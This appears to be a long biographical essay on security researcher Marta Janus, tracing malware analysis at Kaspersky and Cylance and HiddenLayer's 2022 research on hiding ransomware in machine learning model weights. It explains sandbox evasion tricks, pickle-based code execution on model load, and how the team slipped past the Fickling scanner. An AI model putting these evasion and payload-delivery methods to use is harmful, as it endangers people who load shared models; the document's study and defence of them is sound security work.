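# Marta Janus: from malware analysis to adversarial machine learning research

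## How Janus entered security, and the career in outline

Marta Janus is a security researcher at HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells products to protect AI systems. Janus previously spent more than a decade analysing malware (software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer), first at the Russian anti-virus company Kaspersky Lab and then at Cylance, an American competitor that BlackBerry bought. At HiddenLayer, Janus has worked on attacks against machine learning systems. In 2022, Janus and colleagues there showed that a trained model's file can carry ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data for money, and run it when somebody loads the model.

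A malware analyst asks what a file will do to the machine that opens it, and Janus went on to ask the same about machine learning models. In *Malice in Chains*, a talk for the CanSecWest security conference in 2024, Janus called models "essentially code" and complained that nobody routinely signs them or scans them for malware. The later work may be mostly the earlier work applied to a new kind of file, but that depends on what Janus did at the anti-virus companies and on how much of the outlook belonged to Janus's colleagues.

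### From archaeology to anti-virus work

Most public information about how Janus's career began comes from SC Media's *How Hidden Layer’s Marta Janus is safeguarding AI from adversaries*, a profile in a series on women in IT security. The profile is undated but mentions an award from the 2023 RSA Conference, a large security trade event. Janus recalled those early steps by email, at least fourteen years later.

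At school Janus was interested in philosophy, ancient history and literature, which led to a master's degree in archaeology. Janus did not own a personal computer until after turning twenty. A Trojan horse (a malicious program disguised as a harmless one) then infected Janus's computer in a student dormitory at the University of Lodz in Poland. Janus took removing it as a challenge, which led to learning about operating systems, network security and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code). Online courses did not exist yet, so Janus learned by experimenting and reading documentation.

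Janus also graduated in computer science from Częstochowa University of Technology, according to Recon's *Marta Janus* (2013), a speaker biography for a reverse engineering conference in Montreal. SC Media does not mention this degree, which complicates the story of the self-taught archaeologist but does not make it false. Janus had both degrees by 2013, but neither source dates them, so the formal training may have come before the first security job or alongside it. It is also not quite certain that the archaeology degree is from Lodz, since SC Media places the dormitory there but does not name the university that awarded the degree.

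### What a malware analyst does

Anti-virus companies receive suspicious files, and an analyst has to find out what each one does. The source code is usually unavailable, so the analyst reads the machine instructions, or runs the program in an isolated test environment and watches which files it changes and which servers it contacts.

*Rhythmic Parry* (2022), a short report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is an example of what malware analysis produces. It examines a Windows program that had come to the analysts' attention the previous autumn. The program did little harm by itself, but it contacted a server the attackers controlled, downloaded an encrypted file, decrypted it and ran it. That file was the payload, the part of an attack that does the harm. The analysts identified the encryption method (AES-256) and the download protocols, and found that the program survived restarts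 by registering itself as a scheduled task. They also had to get past large stretches of junk code meant only to waste their time.

Junk code is a form of evasion, which covers any technique that keeps malware from being recognised by scanners, test environments or analysts. *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists others, such as compressing, encoding or encrypting a payload, and sometimes making the victim enter a password to unpack it. An analyst who has spent years on such files knows that the dangerous part may look like meaningless data.

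The findings then go into products and into threat intelligence, which is the collection and analysis of evidence about attackers, their tools and their servers. An analyst who joined Kaspersky in 2010, about when Janus did, wrote routines for removing viruses from infected files, according to a biography in the company's *Threat Research Team*. From 2014 the analyst looked for flaws in ransomware's encryption so that victims could recover their data without paying.

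### Kaspersky, Cylance and BlackBerry

Janus joined Kaspersky's Polish office in 2009 as a threat analyst and moved to its Global Research and Analysis Team, the company's group for investigating major threats, at the beginning of 2010. For almost three years Janus worked from Częstochowa and followed threats in Poland. By the time of the 2013 conference Janus was a malware researcher in Oxford, mainly interested in malware for systems other than Windows: Linux and Unix machines, phones, and network devices such as routers. Recon's *Marta Janus* (2014) lists the same job title but gives London as the location, and by then the emphasis had shifted to reverse engineering advanced threats. Janus spoke about commercial spyware at the 2013 conference and about evasive malware at Recon in 2014.

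No public biography dates Janus's move from Kaspersky to Cylance. The best evidence is *Marta Janus*, an undated contributor page on the security news site Dark Reading, which lists Janus as a senior principal threat researcher at Cylance with "more than eight years" in the anti-malware industry. Counted from 2009, that dates the page to about 2017 or 2018, so Janus changed employers between the 2014 conference and roughly 2018.

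Janus probably came to BlackBerry through its takeover of Cylance rather than by changing jobs. By December 2019 the research team was publishing as "BlackBerry Cylance", the name used on *Meet PyXie* (2019), a report on previously unnamed malware. Janus's later biographies list both companies among the places that published Janus's work, as would be expected if Janus had stayed through the takeover.

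Cylance's anti-virus product relied on a machine learning model to decide whether a file was malicious, whereas older products relied heavily on lists of known bad files. Malware researchers there could work closely with the model. James Ballard, later a co-founder of HiddenLayer, did malware research at Cylance and BlackBerry. HiddenLayer describes that job as reverse engineering, categorizing threats, and working closely with data scientists on the main anti-virus product. It is not known whether Janus's job had the same mix, and there is some reason to doubt it, because Janus told SC Media that the later change of field meant learning from scratch a second time.

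### HiddenLayer from 2022

HiddenLayer began in March 2022. On 23 August that year, it announced a research team called Synaptic Adversarial Intelligence (SAI), whose members had backgrounds in malware detection, threat intelligence, reverse engineering, digital forensics and attacks on machine learning (HiddenLayer, 2022). The announcement quotes Tom Bonner, then the company's senior director for adversarial machine learning research, but does not mention Janus.

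Janus's own starting date is missing too. HiddenLayer's company page dates Janus's entry in the SAI team 1 September 2022, which is more likely the day somebody created the entry than Janus's first day at work. The chief executive's entry is dated 23 August 2022, five months after the company's founding, and three other researchers and three board members share a single date in December 2023. It is safe to say only that Janus was at HiddenLayer by about the start of September 2022.

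Others made the same move as Janus. Bonner, Eoin Wickens and Jim Simpson all appear as BlackBerry staff on the speaker list for BlackBerry's *Finding Beacons in the Dark*, a discussion of the team's book on tracking attackers' servers, and all three later worked at HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer's founders, Christopher Sestito, Tanner Burns and Ballard, had been at Cylance. A good part of an anti-virus research group therefore took up machine learning security at around the same time. Because so many of the people involved had the same background, it is harder to attribute the direction of the research to any one person's background.

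Sources give different titles for Janus at HiddenLayer. One is "principal adversarial threat researcher". SC Media and conference listings, including one for a talk by Bonner and Janus (2024) in Lisbon, use "principal researcher". The research team's page, HiddenLayer's *Advancing the Science of AI Security*, lists the current title as principal security researcher. There is no sign that the differences reflect promotions.

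Janus's employer, HiddenLayer, has grown considerably since 2022. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reported a new investment round in September 2026, partly to protect AI coding agents while they run.

### Trained models and the attacks on them

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. HiddenLayer's *Sleeping With One AI Open* (2022), an introductory article without a byline, uses the example of a model that recognises cats. (Janus and Wickens gave a talk with the same title at the BSidesSF conference in 2023.) Developers collect many pictures, label each one "cat" or "not cat", and run them through a set of mathematical functions. In a neural network, the most common design today, these functions contain adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the model's answers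 mostly match the labels. The model can then sort pictures it was not trained on.

A trained model consists of a set of weights and a description of how to combine them. To keep or share the model, developers serialize it, meaning they save it as a file that can be loaded again. Anyone who downloads a ready-made model is downloading such a file.

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems. In the term's narrow sense, the attacker works on the model through its inputs and outputs. The oldest example is probably spam: spammers added words typical of honest messages to their own, and filters that classified mail by its words let it through. Attackers can also corrupt the examples from which a model learns, or steal a model without touching its file by sending it many queries and training a copy on the answers.

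In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's anti-virus model. In *The Tactics Techniques of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kristin Sestito (2022; not the founder of the same surname) explains that the firm submitted inputs, observed how the model classified them and inferred which features affected the result. Certain strings of text had a large effect, and when they were embedded in a malicious file, the model classified the file as benign.

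HiddenLayer traces its founding to a 2019 attack on Cylance's model, which it says allowed "attackers" to make files that could infect every customer. This very probably refers to researchers showing that such an attack was possible, not to an actual outbreak. The company's account does not mention Janus, but it shows how closely malware analysis and adversarial machine learning were related at Cylance, where fooling the model meant hiding malware from a scanner.

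The wide sense includes attacks on everything around the model, especially the model file. HiddenLayer's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), another article without a byline, argued that attackers were turning from the algorithm to the way people store and distribute models. Its main example was pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, which can run code when a file is loaded. Python's documentation had carried a warning about this weakness since at least 2011.

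Two kinds of attack on models are easy to confuse. An attacker with access to a model can plant a backdoor in it, so that it works normally until it meets a secret trigger and then makes the wrong prediction the attacker wants, such as approving a loan. An attacker can also put ordinary malware in the model's file, which harms the computer that loads it, whatever the model predicts. Sestito calls these files "trojanized models" and concedes that they are not adversarial machine learning in the strictest sense.

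Under the narrow definition, the 2022 ransomware work hardly belongs to the field, because it is malware delivered in an unusual container. HiddenLayer has a commercial reason to prefer the wide definition, since it sells a scanner for model files, but the risk is the same under either definition. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sells no such product, and its *Summary of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* draws much the same distinction between manipulation of models, which can be hard to defend against, and traditional attacks on AI systems, which developers often neglect.

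Janus's biographies use the phrase "adversarial machine learning attacks" without specifying which sense is meant. SC Media's account is more specific. It says that after working on malware, Janus set out to learn how attackers could use AI to deliver traditional malware payloads, which is a question about the file.

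## Malware research at Kaspersky, Cylance and BlackBerry, 2009 to 2022

### Routers as a hiding place

One of Janus's longer publications at Kaspersky was *Heads of the Hydra*, an article on malware for home routers and modems. It probably dates from 2011 or 2012. Janus is clearly the author, because Kaspersky's *The tale of one thousand and one DSL modems*, on attacks in Brazil, repeats the article's closing advice word for word and credits Janus.

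A home router is a small computer, usually running Linux, that customers get from their internet provider and then forget about. Janus gave several reasons why routers were easy to attack. Their factory passwords were widely known, and nothing forced owners to change them. Some manufacturers left remote administration switched on or built in a hidden account for support staff. Bugs in the firmware (the software stored in the device) went unfixed for years, and neither manufacturers nor owners took the problem seriously.

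Even a strong password did not always protect a router. Most routers supported UPnP, a set of protocols that lets devices on a network configure each other without a password, so a malicious web page could use the Flash plug-in in a visitor's browser to change the router's settings.

The most profitable setting to change was the router's DNS server, which translates a web address into the numerical address of a machine. In a 2007 attack in Mexico, criminals sent millions of people an email containing a hidden request to the recipient's router. On vulnerable models, the request redirected a bank's web address to a copy of the bank's site with one extra field, for the code that authorised transactions.

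Janus's main example was Psyb0t, the first malware found in circulation that ran on the routers themselves. Terry Baume, an Australian researcher, noticed it in firewall logs in January 2009. An infected router connected to a chat server, joined a channel and read its commands from the channel's topic line. The usual command was to scan for other routers. Psyb0t tried the factory username and password on each one. If those failed, it requested a page that on some models returned the whole configuration file, including the password in plain text. Once it had access, it downloaded a copy of itself, ran it and reported success to its operator. The new copy then blocked the port used by Telnet, an old remote login service.

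Psyb0t existed only in the router's working memory, because the firmware was usually read-only. Restarting the router removed it, but the weak password or faulty firmware remained, so the router was likely to be infected again.

Psyb0t's defences against analysis were weak. Its author had compressed the program with a common tool, UPX, and damaged the file's header so that the standard unpacker would fail. Janus called the damaged header primitive obfuscation, and an analyst only had to put back the missing characters "UPX!" to repair it. The program decrypted its commands by subtracting each byte of a fixed key from the corresponding byte of the encrypted text. The key was in the program, so anyone who found the decryption routine could read all the commands.

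In March 2009, after the botnet (the network of infected devices) had attacked a website and drawn attention, its operator told every copy to shut down. In a farewell message, the operator claimed 80,000 infections and said the botnet was for research. Janus found the research purpose "fairly dubious". The number is also hard to check. *Revealing and Analysing Modem Malware*, by Celeda, Krejci and Krmicek, gives an estimate of 80,000 to 100,000 devices without explaining its basis, so the estimate may partly rest on the operator's claim.

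Janus thought nobody knew how common router malware was, because researchers had mostly found it by accident when it attacked them. Celeda and colleagues partly addressed this problem by monitoring their university's network for attempts to open Telnet connections from October 2009 to July 2011. They could recognise likely infected modems by the size of the first packet. But after they warned other security teams about one botnet in February 2010, its operators removed the university from their target list, and the number of scans fell.

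The researchers estimated that that botnet, nicknamed Chuck Norris after a phrase in its code, had more than 30,000 devices. Janus found that its program and Psyb0t's used the same compression tool, sometimes with the header damaged in the same way, and shared a method of encrypting text and an attack on D-Link routers. A third program, found in Latin America in March 2010, shared an encryption key and some server addresses with Chuck Norris, and Janus concluded that it was most probably a direct descendant. The key and addresses are better evidence than the general similarities, because anyone could have borrowed code from Hydra, an earlier tool whose source code had circulated on underground forums since 2008.

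### How the router predictions turned out

Janus ended the article with seven predictions: attacks on devices with ARM processors, attacks on manufacturers' own operating systems, malware that survives a restart, more reuse of existing Linux malware, better exploits, better obfuscation, and malware that works across several platforms. None included a date or a number, so most would be hard to prove wrong. The warnings in the body of the article are easier to test.

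In Brazil, attackers had been exploiting a firmware flaw in DSL modems since 2011. Janus's colleague Fabio Assolini presented the case at a conference in September 2012. In *DSL modem hack used to infect millions with banking fraud malware*, Goodin (2012) cited a figure from Brazil's computer emergency team of more than 4.5 million compromised modems. The attackers ran two scripts from their own server to obtain each modem's password, point its DNS setting at one of about 40 malicious servers and change the password to lock the owner out. No malware had to stay on the modem. Janus had pointed out in the router article that a program could change the DNS setting and exit, leaving a device that looked clean.

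Mirai, the best-known malware of this kind, spread by guessing factory passwords. The Virus Bulletin conference paper *Absolutely routed!! Why routers are the new bullseye in cyber attacks* (2019) attributes Mirai's success to those passwords and to its author's release of the source code, which others then reused. Kaspersky's *New wave of Mirai attacking home routers* (2016) links it to widespread router problems among DSL customers in Germany that November. Mirai's record supports what Janus said about passwords and the reuse of Linux code, but it gives less support to the prediction of better exploits, since Mirai did well without them. The 2019 paper also describes single programs carrying exploits for many devices, which is close to the cross-platform malware Janus expected.

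The prediction about restarts was more specific, because all the router malware Janus had examined disappeared when the power went off. According to Trend Micro's *Cyclops Blink Sets Sights on Asus Routers*, researchers discovered the VPNFilter botnet in 2018. It had reportedly infected hundreds of thousands of routers and storage devices, and some were still infected two years later. This is consistent with malware that survives a restart, but the devices could also have been repeatedly reinfected.

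Unpatched routers are still a problem. Ars Technica's *14,000 routers are infected by malware that's highly resistant to takedowns* (2026) describes KadNap, which infects routers through flaws their owners have not patched and uses them to carry other criminals' traffic anonymously. Janus's list of what attackers might do with a router did not include this use.

Janus wrote in the article that a router was an ideal place for malware because nobody thought about its security and desktop anti-virus products did not check it. A decade later, while working on machine learning, Janus complained that model files were neglected in much the same way.

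### Snakso: a rootkit in a web server

In November 2012 Kaspersky published *New 64-bit Linux Rootkit Doing iFrame Injections*, an analysis of a program it named Snakso. The text does not name its author, but it was probably Janus, whose stated interests at the time included Linux malware.

A rootkit is malware that alters the operating system to hide itself. Snakso altered the kernel, the core of the system, which handles files, memory and network traffic for every other program. It found where the kernel kept certain functions in memory, then either overwrote them or replaced their addresses so that calls to them reached the rootkit's code. Because several of these functions listed or read files, Snakso could hide its own files and the line in a startup script that loaded it.

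Snakso's purpose was to infect people who visited websites on the compromised server. A Linux web server passes each page to a kernel function, tcp_sendmsg, which prepares the data for sending. Snakso replaced this function with its own version, which inserted an iframe, web code that loads a second page inside the first. The visitor's browser then fetched whatever the attackers had put on that second page.

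Attackers had usually made such additions with a script on the website, which an administrator could find by reading the site's files. Snakso changed pages only as the server sent them, so the files on disk could be clean while every visitor received the addition. An administrator who inspected the files through the server itself would have had little chance of finding the cause.

The program looked unfinished. It still contained debugging information, some functions did not fully work, and its author had built it for one version of the kernel in Debian, a popular Linux system. Snakso fetched the code to insert from a control server, but Kaspersky could not connect to that server on the port the malware used, so the article explains how the rootkit delivered its payload but not what the payload was.

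Kaspersky did not discover Snakso. Somebody had posted the sample to Full Disclosure, a public security mailing list, a few days before Kaspersky published its analysis. The security company CrowdStrike published its own analysis at about the same time as Kaspersky, and the Kaspersky author called it excellent and recommended it to readers.

### HackingTeam's spyware

Janus and Nicolas Brulez had an hour at the Recon conference on 21 June 2013 to present their reverse engineering of Remote Control System, a commercial product from the Italian company HackingTeam. Recon published their abstract as *In-depth Reverse Engineering of HackingTeam's Remote Control System* (2013). HackingTeam advertised the product to police and intelligence agencies as a way around encryption. Encryption protects a message while it travels, but the sender's and recipient's devices have to show it in readable form.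 The software ran on the device, collected information there and sent it to the customer over its own encrypted connection.

According to the abstract, installation usually began with a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet. The exploit ran a small program that stole some information and downloaded the main spyware. This program had a valid digital signature, which lets a computer check who issued a file and whether it has been altered since. A signature does not show that the issuer is honest, and that limit also applies to signed machine learning models, which Janus later called for.

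Brulez and Janus set out to show that the same developers had written the signed program and the spyware, using a method they called code profiling. Programmers reuse their own functions and have habits in how they encrypt text or handle errors, and some of these traits remain in the compiled program. Janus had compared router botnets in a similar way. At best, code profiling identifies the maker of a tool, and investigators need other evidence to determine which customer used it and against whom.

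HackingTeam said it sold its spyware only to governments. The speakers wrote that the spyware had appeared in recent months in attacks on human rights activists and political dissidents from Africa, South America and the Middle East. They compared it with FinSpy, a similar product that the research group Citizen Lab had reported on, and argued that a seller could avoid export controls by using companies in other countries, such as Panama. They also thought the spyware might have led to arrests and convictions.

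According to the abstract, 90 percent of the hour-long talk would cover the malicious code, including its monitoring functions, its rootkit and its defences against analysis, leaving little time for the politics. There is no public record of how the two speakers divided the work.

### From hiding to passing as harmless

Janus returned to Recon alone on 27 June 2014 to give a half-hour talk on evasion. The talk is better evidence of Janus's own thinking than the joint work, and the abstract in Recon's *Going gets tough* (2014) is clearly argued.

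Janus wrote that a few years earlier, malware authors had wanted to hide their programs from the operating system. Programs that managed this usually escaped anti-virus products too. Criminal groups used kernel rootkits such as TDSS and ZeroAccess to protect spyware and banking Trojans. The state-sponsored programs Stuxnet and Duqu also had components that hid them. Then Microsoft made the Windows kernel harder to tamper with, anti-virus products improved, and rootkits were no longer worth the effort.

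Researchers had demonstrated an even more powerful rootkit, which moves the whole operating system into a virtual machine under the malware's control. Janus pointed out that criminals never adopted it, because it was too complicated. She also doubted that they needed to hide malware so completely, since it may be enough for it to look like an ordinary program and pass the security checks.

Those checks increasingly meant running a suspicious file in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or an emulator (software that imitates a computer). Malware could defeat both by doing nothing harmful while under observation. The talk covered ways to recognise or bypass the test environment, and two techniques that exploit ordinary Windows features.

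The first uses window messages. Windows notifies a program of events such as mouse clicks and timers by sending it messages, which a function in the program handles. A malware author can put the harmful code in that function. An emulator that does not reproduce the messages properly never reaches the code, and an analyst reading the program from top to bottom can easily lose track of the order in which the code runs.

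The other technique uses structured exception handling (SEH), which lets a Windows program choose a function to run when an error occurs. The malware causes an error on purpose, for example by reading from an invalid address. On a real computer, Windows then runs that function, which contains the harmful code. A crude emulator stops at the error without detecting anything suspicious.

Janus described a "slow but clear decline" in widespread rootkit-protected malware over three years, and noted that most recently discovered targeted campaigns had no kernel component. The abstract gives no counts, so the claim rests on her judgement as an experienced analyst. It is also slightly at odds with the Snakso article, which had predicted more malware of Snakso's kind less than two years earlier. Both can be right, since the talk was mostly about Windows desktops and Snakso attacked Linux servers.

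### Team reports at Cylance and BlackBerry

Janus's work is much harder to trace after the move to Cylance because the company tended to sign its threat reports as a team. A 2018 white paper on a hacking group called OceanLotus, now hosted by BlackBerry (2018), credits the threat research team and names no individuals. Tom Bonner, then Cylance's director of threat research and later Janus's colleague at HiddenLayer, discussed the paper with the press in TechSpective's *Cylance Report Reveals Malware and Tactics of OceanLotus Group* (2018). Nothing connects Janus with the paper beyond employment at Cylance, which is not enough to assume a contribution.

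The white paper describes the malware the team was handling, including three remote access tools that OceanLotus had written to imitate the victim organisation's own software libraries, with network traffic tailored to each target. Much of the malware ran only in memory and left nothing on disk. The group also relied heavily on Beacon, a component of the commercial product Cobalt Strike, which became the subject of the only substantial BlackBerry publication that names Janus.

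That publication is the book *Finding Beacons in the Dark*. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) lists the book's authors as T.J. O'Leary, T. Bonner, M. Janus, D. Given, E. Wickens and J. Simpson. Four of the six (Bonner, Janus, Wickens and Simpson) later worked at HiddenLayer. Wickens's SANS biography, *Eoin Wickens*, still mentions co-writing a book on threat intelligence. The four had therefore produced a long piece of research together before any of them published on machine learning at HiddenLayer, though the author list doesn't show who wrote which part.

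### How to find a Cobalt Strike server

Cobalt Strike is a tool for red teams, the security professionals who attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. Criminals also use it, often in cracked or leaked copies. It means they don't have to write their own malware, and investigators have trouble identifying who is behind an attack because so many groups use the same tool. BlackBerry (2021) cited a 161 percent rise in criminal use in a year.

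The product has a server, called Team Server, and a payload, called Beacon, that runs on each compromised machine. Parssegny and colleagues describe how the two communicate. Beacon contacts the server and identifies itself at intervals the operator chooses. The server replies with commands, or with a standard answer if there are none. Beacon carries out the commands and sends the results in a separate request.

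The operator can disguise all this with a "malleable profile", a configuration file that sets the interval between contacts, the encoding of the data and the details of each web request. With the right profile, Beacon's traffic resembles visits to a well-known site such as Amazon. This applies the strategy from Janus's 2014 talk to network traffic, because the connection is visible but looks ordinary.

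BlackBerry's team used a system that searched the internet for Team Servers, rather than waiting for Beacon to appear on a customer's network. The system collected the Beacon payloads those servers delivered and extracted the configuration from each. A Beacon has to contain its configuration because it specifies which server to contact and how. The team then compared configurations across many servers, looking for clusters that belonged to known groups and for links between attacks that had seemed unrelated.

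In *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*, NCC Group explains how it also carried out the first two steps. It recognised Team Servers by an anomalous space in their replies, then used the attackers' own delivery mechanism to collect samples, sending each server a specially constructed web request that made it return a Beacon.

Such a search can find a server before its operator attacks anyone, which gives defenders time to block it. Steve Miller, a researcher at the security company Stairwell, wrote in BlackBerry's *All Your Beacon Are Belong to Us* that the work began as a project to detect Cobalt Strike and grew into an automated platform for collecting data in bulk. The book included detection rules and scripts.

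The method misses careful operators. NCC Group conceded that its collection lacked servers that were properly hidden or did not hand out payloads automatically. It also could not reliably tell pirated copies from licensed ones, so a list gathered this way probably includes servers used for legitimate security tests. A shared configuration is weak evidence of a shared owner because operators can copy profiles from a public collection. Links between servers are more convincing when several unusual details match.

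Defenders can also look for Beacon's traffic on their own networks. Parssegny and colleagues trained machine learning models on the size, direction and timing of packets, which encryption does not conceal. They tested four profiles, each imitating a different website, and reported average F1 scores between 0.78 and 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and 1 is perfect. Their approach does not depend on identifying the server, but it can only raise an alarm after a machine inside the network is compromised.

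### The 2019 bypass of Cylance's model

In 2019, while Janus's team studied how malware disguised itself, outside researchers at Skylight Cyber got malicious files past the model in Cylance's own product by adding strings of text to them.

As in the evasion Janus had described at Recon five years earlier, the malware got through by looking like an acceptable program, but the mechanism was different. The malware in Janus's talk had to detect or outwit a test environment while running. Cylance's model judged a file by its features, and the added text changed those features without changing what the program did. To get malware past the model, Skylight Cyber only had to know which features could sway it.

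HiddenLayer's founders concluded from the bypass that machine learning models needed their own protection. Janus was probably working at Cylance at the time, but there is no public record of Janus helping to discover the bypass, repair the product or decide to found HiddenLayer three years later.

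## Hiding ransomware in a machine learning model, 2022

When HiddenLayer announced its SAI team in August 2022, most research on attacking machine learning was about the mathematics of fooling a model. HiddenLayer noted that researchers had also begun studying how developers package and deploy models. In *Synaptic Adversarial Intelligence Introduction*, Bonner promised blog posts, talks and open-source tools for simulating attacks, and hoped the team's work would "empower attackers and defenders alike".

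In *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, published on 6 December, Wickens, Janus and Bonner (2022) asked whether a model could deliver ransomware without security products detecting it. They hid ransomware among the weights of a freely available image classifier and changed the file so that loading the model ran the ransomware, but the classifier still worked.

The project was probably under way when HiddenLayer announced the team. Wickens said in The CyberWire's *Can ransomware turn machines against us?* in February 2023 that the research had taken six to eight months. The three authors had already worked together at BlackBerry. The byline does not show what each of them contributed.

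### Room in the weights

A weight is usually a 32-bit number. One bit gives its sign, eight give its rough size, and the remaining 23 give its digits. The last few bits affect the value so little that an attacker can overwrite them with other data. Hiding data inside something innocent is called steganography, and people had long done it with the pixels of images.

Wickens and colleagues used a weight of -0.0078125 as an example. Its last bit is worth 2⁻³⁰, so changing the last eight bits changes the weight by at most 255 × 2⁻³⁰, or about 0.00000024. Overwriting all 23 fraction bits could nearly double the weight.

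They used ResNet18, which sorts pictures into a thousand categories such as goldfish and great white shark. Its largest layer has 2,359,296 weights. Using three bits of each weight gives 7,077,888 bits of storage, or about 885 kB, and using eight gives about 2.4 MB. That is enough for a good deal of malware, and ResNet18 is small by modern standards. An attacker can also split a payload between layers. The researchers found that they could set some of the last bits to zero as a crude form of compression, again with little loss of accuracy.

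Their post does not give the model's accuracy before and after the change. Janus said in Dark Reading's *Machine Learning Models* that the accuracy was "not visibly affected". The post cites an earlier paper for the general claim.

*EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021) used a cruder method and measured how much accuracy the models lost. The researchers overwrote three of the four bytes in each weight they used and restricted the first byte to a range that kept the number at a plausible size. They fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB model that recognised clothing, and after some retraining it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. With ResNet18 and no retraining, accuracy fell from 69.8 to 69.1 percent with 2.3 MB of malware, and to 60.3 percent with 12.8 MB. A smaller model, MobileNet, fell from 71.9 to 39.7 percent with only 3.4 MB.

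HiddenLayer's method changes each weight far less, so a payload of up to 2.4 MB probably did little harm to ResNet18. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) independently supports this. In its tests, which overwrote the least significant bits of all the weights in various layers, every model could hold a significant amount of data.

Wang and colleagues credit an earlier project, StegoNet (2020), with hiding malware in the least significant bits of weights, which is closer to what HiddenLayer did. EvilModel also assumed that the target computer already had a program to extract and run the malware, which an attacker could install only after breaking in.

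### Why loading a pickle file can run code

HiddenLayer used pickle to fill that gap. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object when it loads the file. Some objects need a particular function to rebuild them, so the instructions can call almost any Python function and supply its inputs. Python does not check whether the function is related to the object, so an attacker can add an instruction that starts another program.

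PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, saved a model as an archive containing its weights and a pickle file with instructions for assembling them. The authors only had to change the pickle file to hijack the model.

Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) had explained this risk 21 months before HiddenLayer's post. The security company added code to a PyTorch model so that loading it would list the files in the current folder and send them to a remote server. It also released Fickling, a tool that can translate a pickle file into readable Python without running it, warn about suspicious instructions, and insert code into the file. When Trail of Bits reported its concerns, PyTorch's maintainers said they would consider more warnings but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from.

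Wickens and colleagues listed sixteen model storage formats and noted whether each could run code when loaded. They marked pickle, the related formats dill, joblib and TorchScript, and NumPy, HDF5, ONNX, POJO and MOJO as unsafe. They marked the other seven as safe: JSON, PMML, MsgPack, Arrow, SavedModel, TFLite and Safetensors, a new format from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

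The list was wrong or incomplete in at least two places. In the slides for their 2024 talk, Janus, Bonner and Wickens said nobody had yet run code through ONNX, though it had another flaw involving file paths. They also warned that a SavedModel file could read and write files on the computer, which may be enough to plant malware for somebody to run later.

### From hidden data to running ransomware

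The researchers used Quantum, a ransomware program that criminals were spreading at the time, partly because it was small and fast. They wrapped it in a short script, hid that script in the model's weights, and put a second script in the pickle file. When PyTorch loaded the model, the second script searched each layer for hidden data, checked that it had recovered the payload intact, and ran it. The ransomware went straight into the memory of the Python program that was loading the model, so anti-virus software that scans files on disk would have had no separate ransomware file to find.

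HiddenLayer's team wanted to avoid detection, but Fickling recognised the functions they used to start the code in the first version. They searched Python's standard library until they found one that Fickling did not flag, and told Trail of Bits about it before publishing. Much of this is common in malware, including a small loader, a concealed payload, no file on disk, and a search for functions the scanner overlooks. The file also passed as something harmless, which was the strategy Janus had described in the 2014 talk on evasion. Wang and colleagues had also presented their method as a way to deliver malware, so the idea did not require the HiddenLayer team's particular experience.

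The demonstration, which the authors recorded on video, used one model and one ransomware sample on a Windows 10 machine. It shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed. In its summary, *Machine Learning is the New Launchpad for Ransomware*, HiddenLayer goes further and claims that the model evaded anti-virus products and endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors what programs do on a computer. In the post, the authors name no such product that they tested, and they concede that EDR might give a better view of an attack with some tuning. The better evidence on anti-virus products again comes from EvilModel. Wang and colleagues submitted some of their models to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many anti-virus engines, and none of the 58 engines flagged them. But those models had no code to start the malware, so the test covered only whether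 the engines could detect hidden malware, not a working attack.

### Detection and defence

Wickens and colleagues also tried to detect the hidden payloads. One test measured entropy, or how random the data looks. The last bits of ordinary weights look almost random, and a plain script hidden there makes them look less random because it contains patterns. Encrypting the script removes those patterns, so the altered bits are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. A second test looked for values unusually far from the average. The team reported "limited success" with these methods, typically only when the payload was an unencrypted script, but gave no error rates.

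They concluded that looking for the code that starts the payload was better than looking for the payload itself. They published a free detection rule, credited to Wickens and dated 16 September 2022, that searches pickle files for the names of dangerous Python functions, including the one Fickling had missed. As with Fickling, an attacker could evade the rule by finding a dangerous function that is not on its list.

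Wang and colleagues suggested destroying a payload, without having to find it, by training the model further or compressing it. Both change the weights, and a program with enough wrong bits will not run. This helps only people who were going to modify the model anyway, and they have to do it before the model causes any harm. With HiddenLayer's attack, loading the model to retrain it would already have started the ransomware.

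Janus told Dark Reading that companies should treat downloaded models "just like any untrusted software", scanning them and testing them in a secure environment before use. Few products could scan models at the time. Developers should use formats that cannot run code and sign their models. Signing would help in the scenario Janus described, in which an attacker breaks into a public repository and replaces a genuine model with a hijacked copy. But it would not protect users from a malicious publisher, as HackingTeam's signed spyware had shown.

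### Awareness and sales

Most of the techniques in the experiment were already known. StegoNet and EvilModel had hidden malware in weights, and Trail of Bits had run code from a model file. HiddenLayer combined the two into an attack that needed only PyTorch on the victim's computer, and demonstrated it with ransomware. Bonner told The CyberWire that the team had taken a known problem to its "logical extreme". The team said it wanted to raise awareness. Demonstrations of this kind usually open the Windows calculator, and the team thought ransomware would make more of an impression on the people responsible for security.

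HiddenLayer also stood to gain from publicising the danger, because it sold protection against it. It had launched its first product platform, which included a scanner for models, on 25 October, six weeks before the post (HiddenLayer, 2022). The post did not advertise the scanner and pointed readers to Fickling, Hugging Face's scanner and the free rule, but the company's summary recommended HiddenLayer's scanning service and security assessments. The company probably wanted both to raise awareness and to make sales. Its commercial interest is a good reason to distrust the broad claims about evading security products, but not the well-documented basic risk.

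The authors also published working code for nearly every step, leaving out one component that already had open-source versions. Bonner said the skill needed was "quite low" and that others had released similar tools before. Still, the post combined the pieces and included a way to bypass Fickling that worked on the day of publication. The extra help to attackers was probably small. In August 2022, four months before the post, Mythic, an attack framework used by both security testers and criminals, had gained a feature for putting its software into pickled models.

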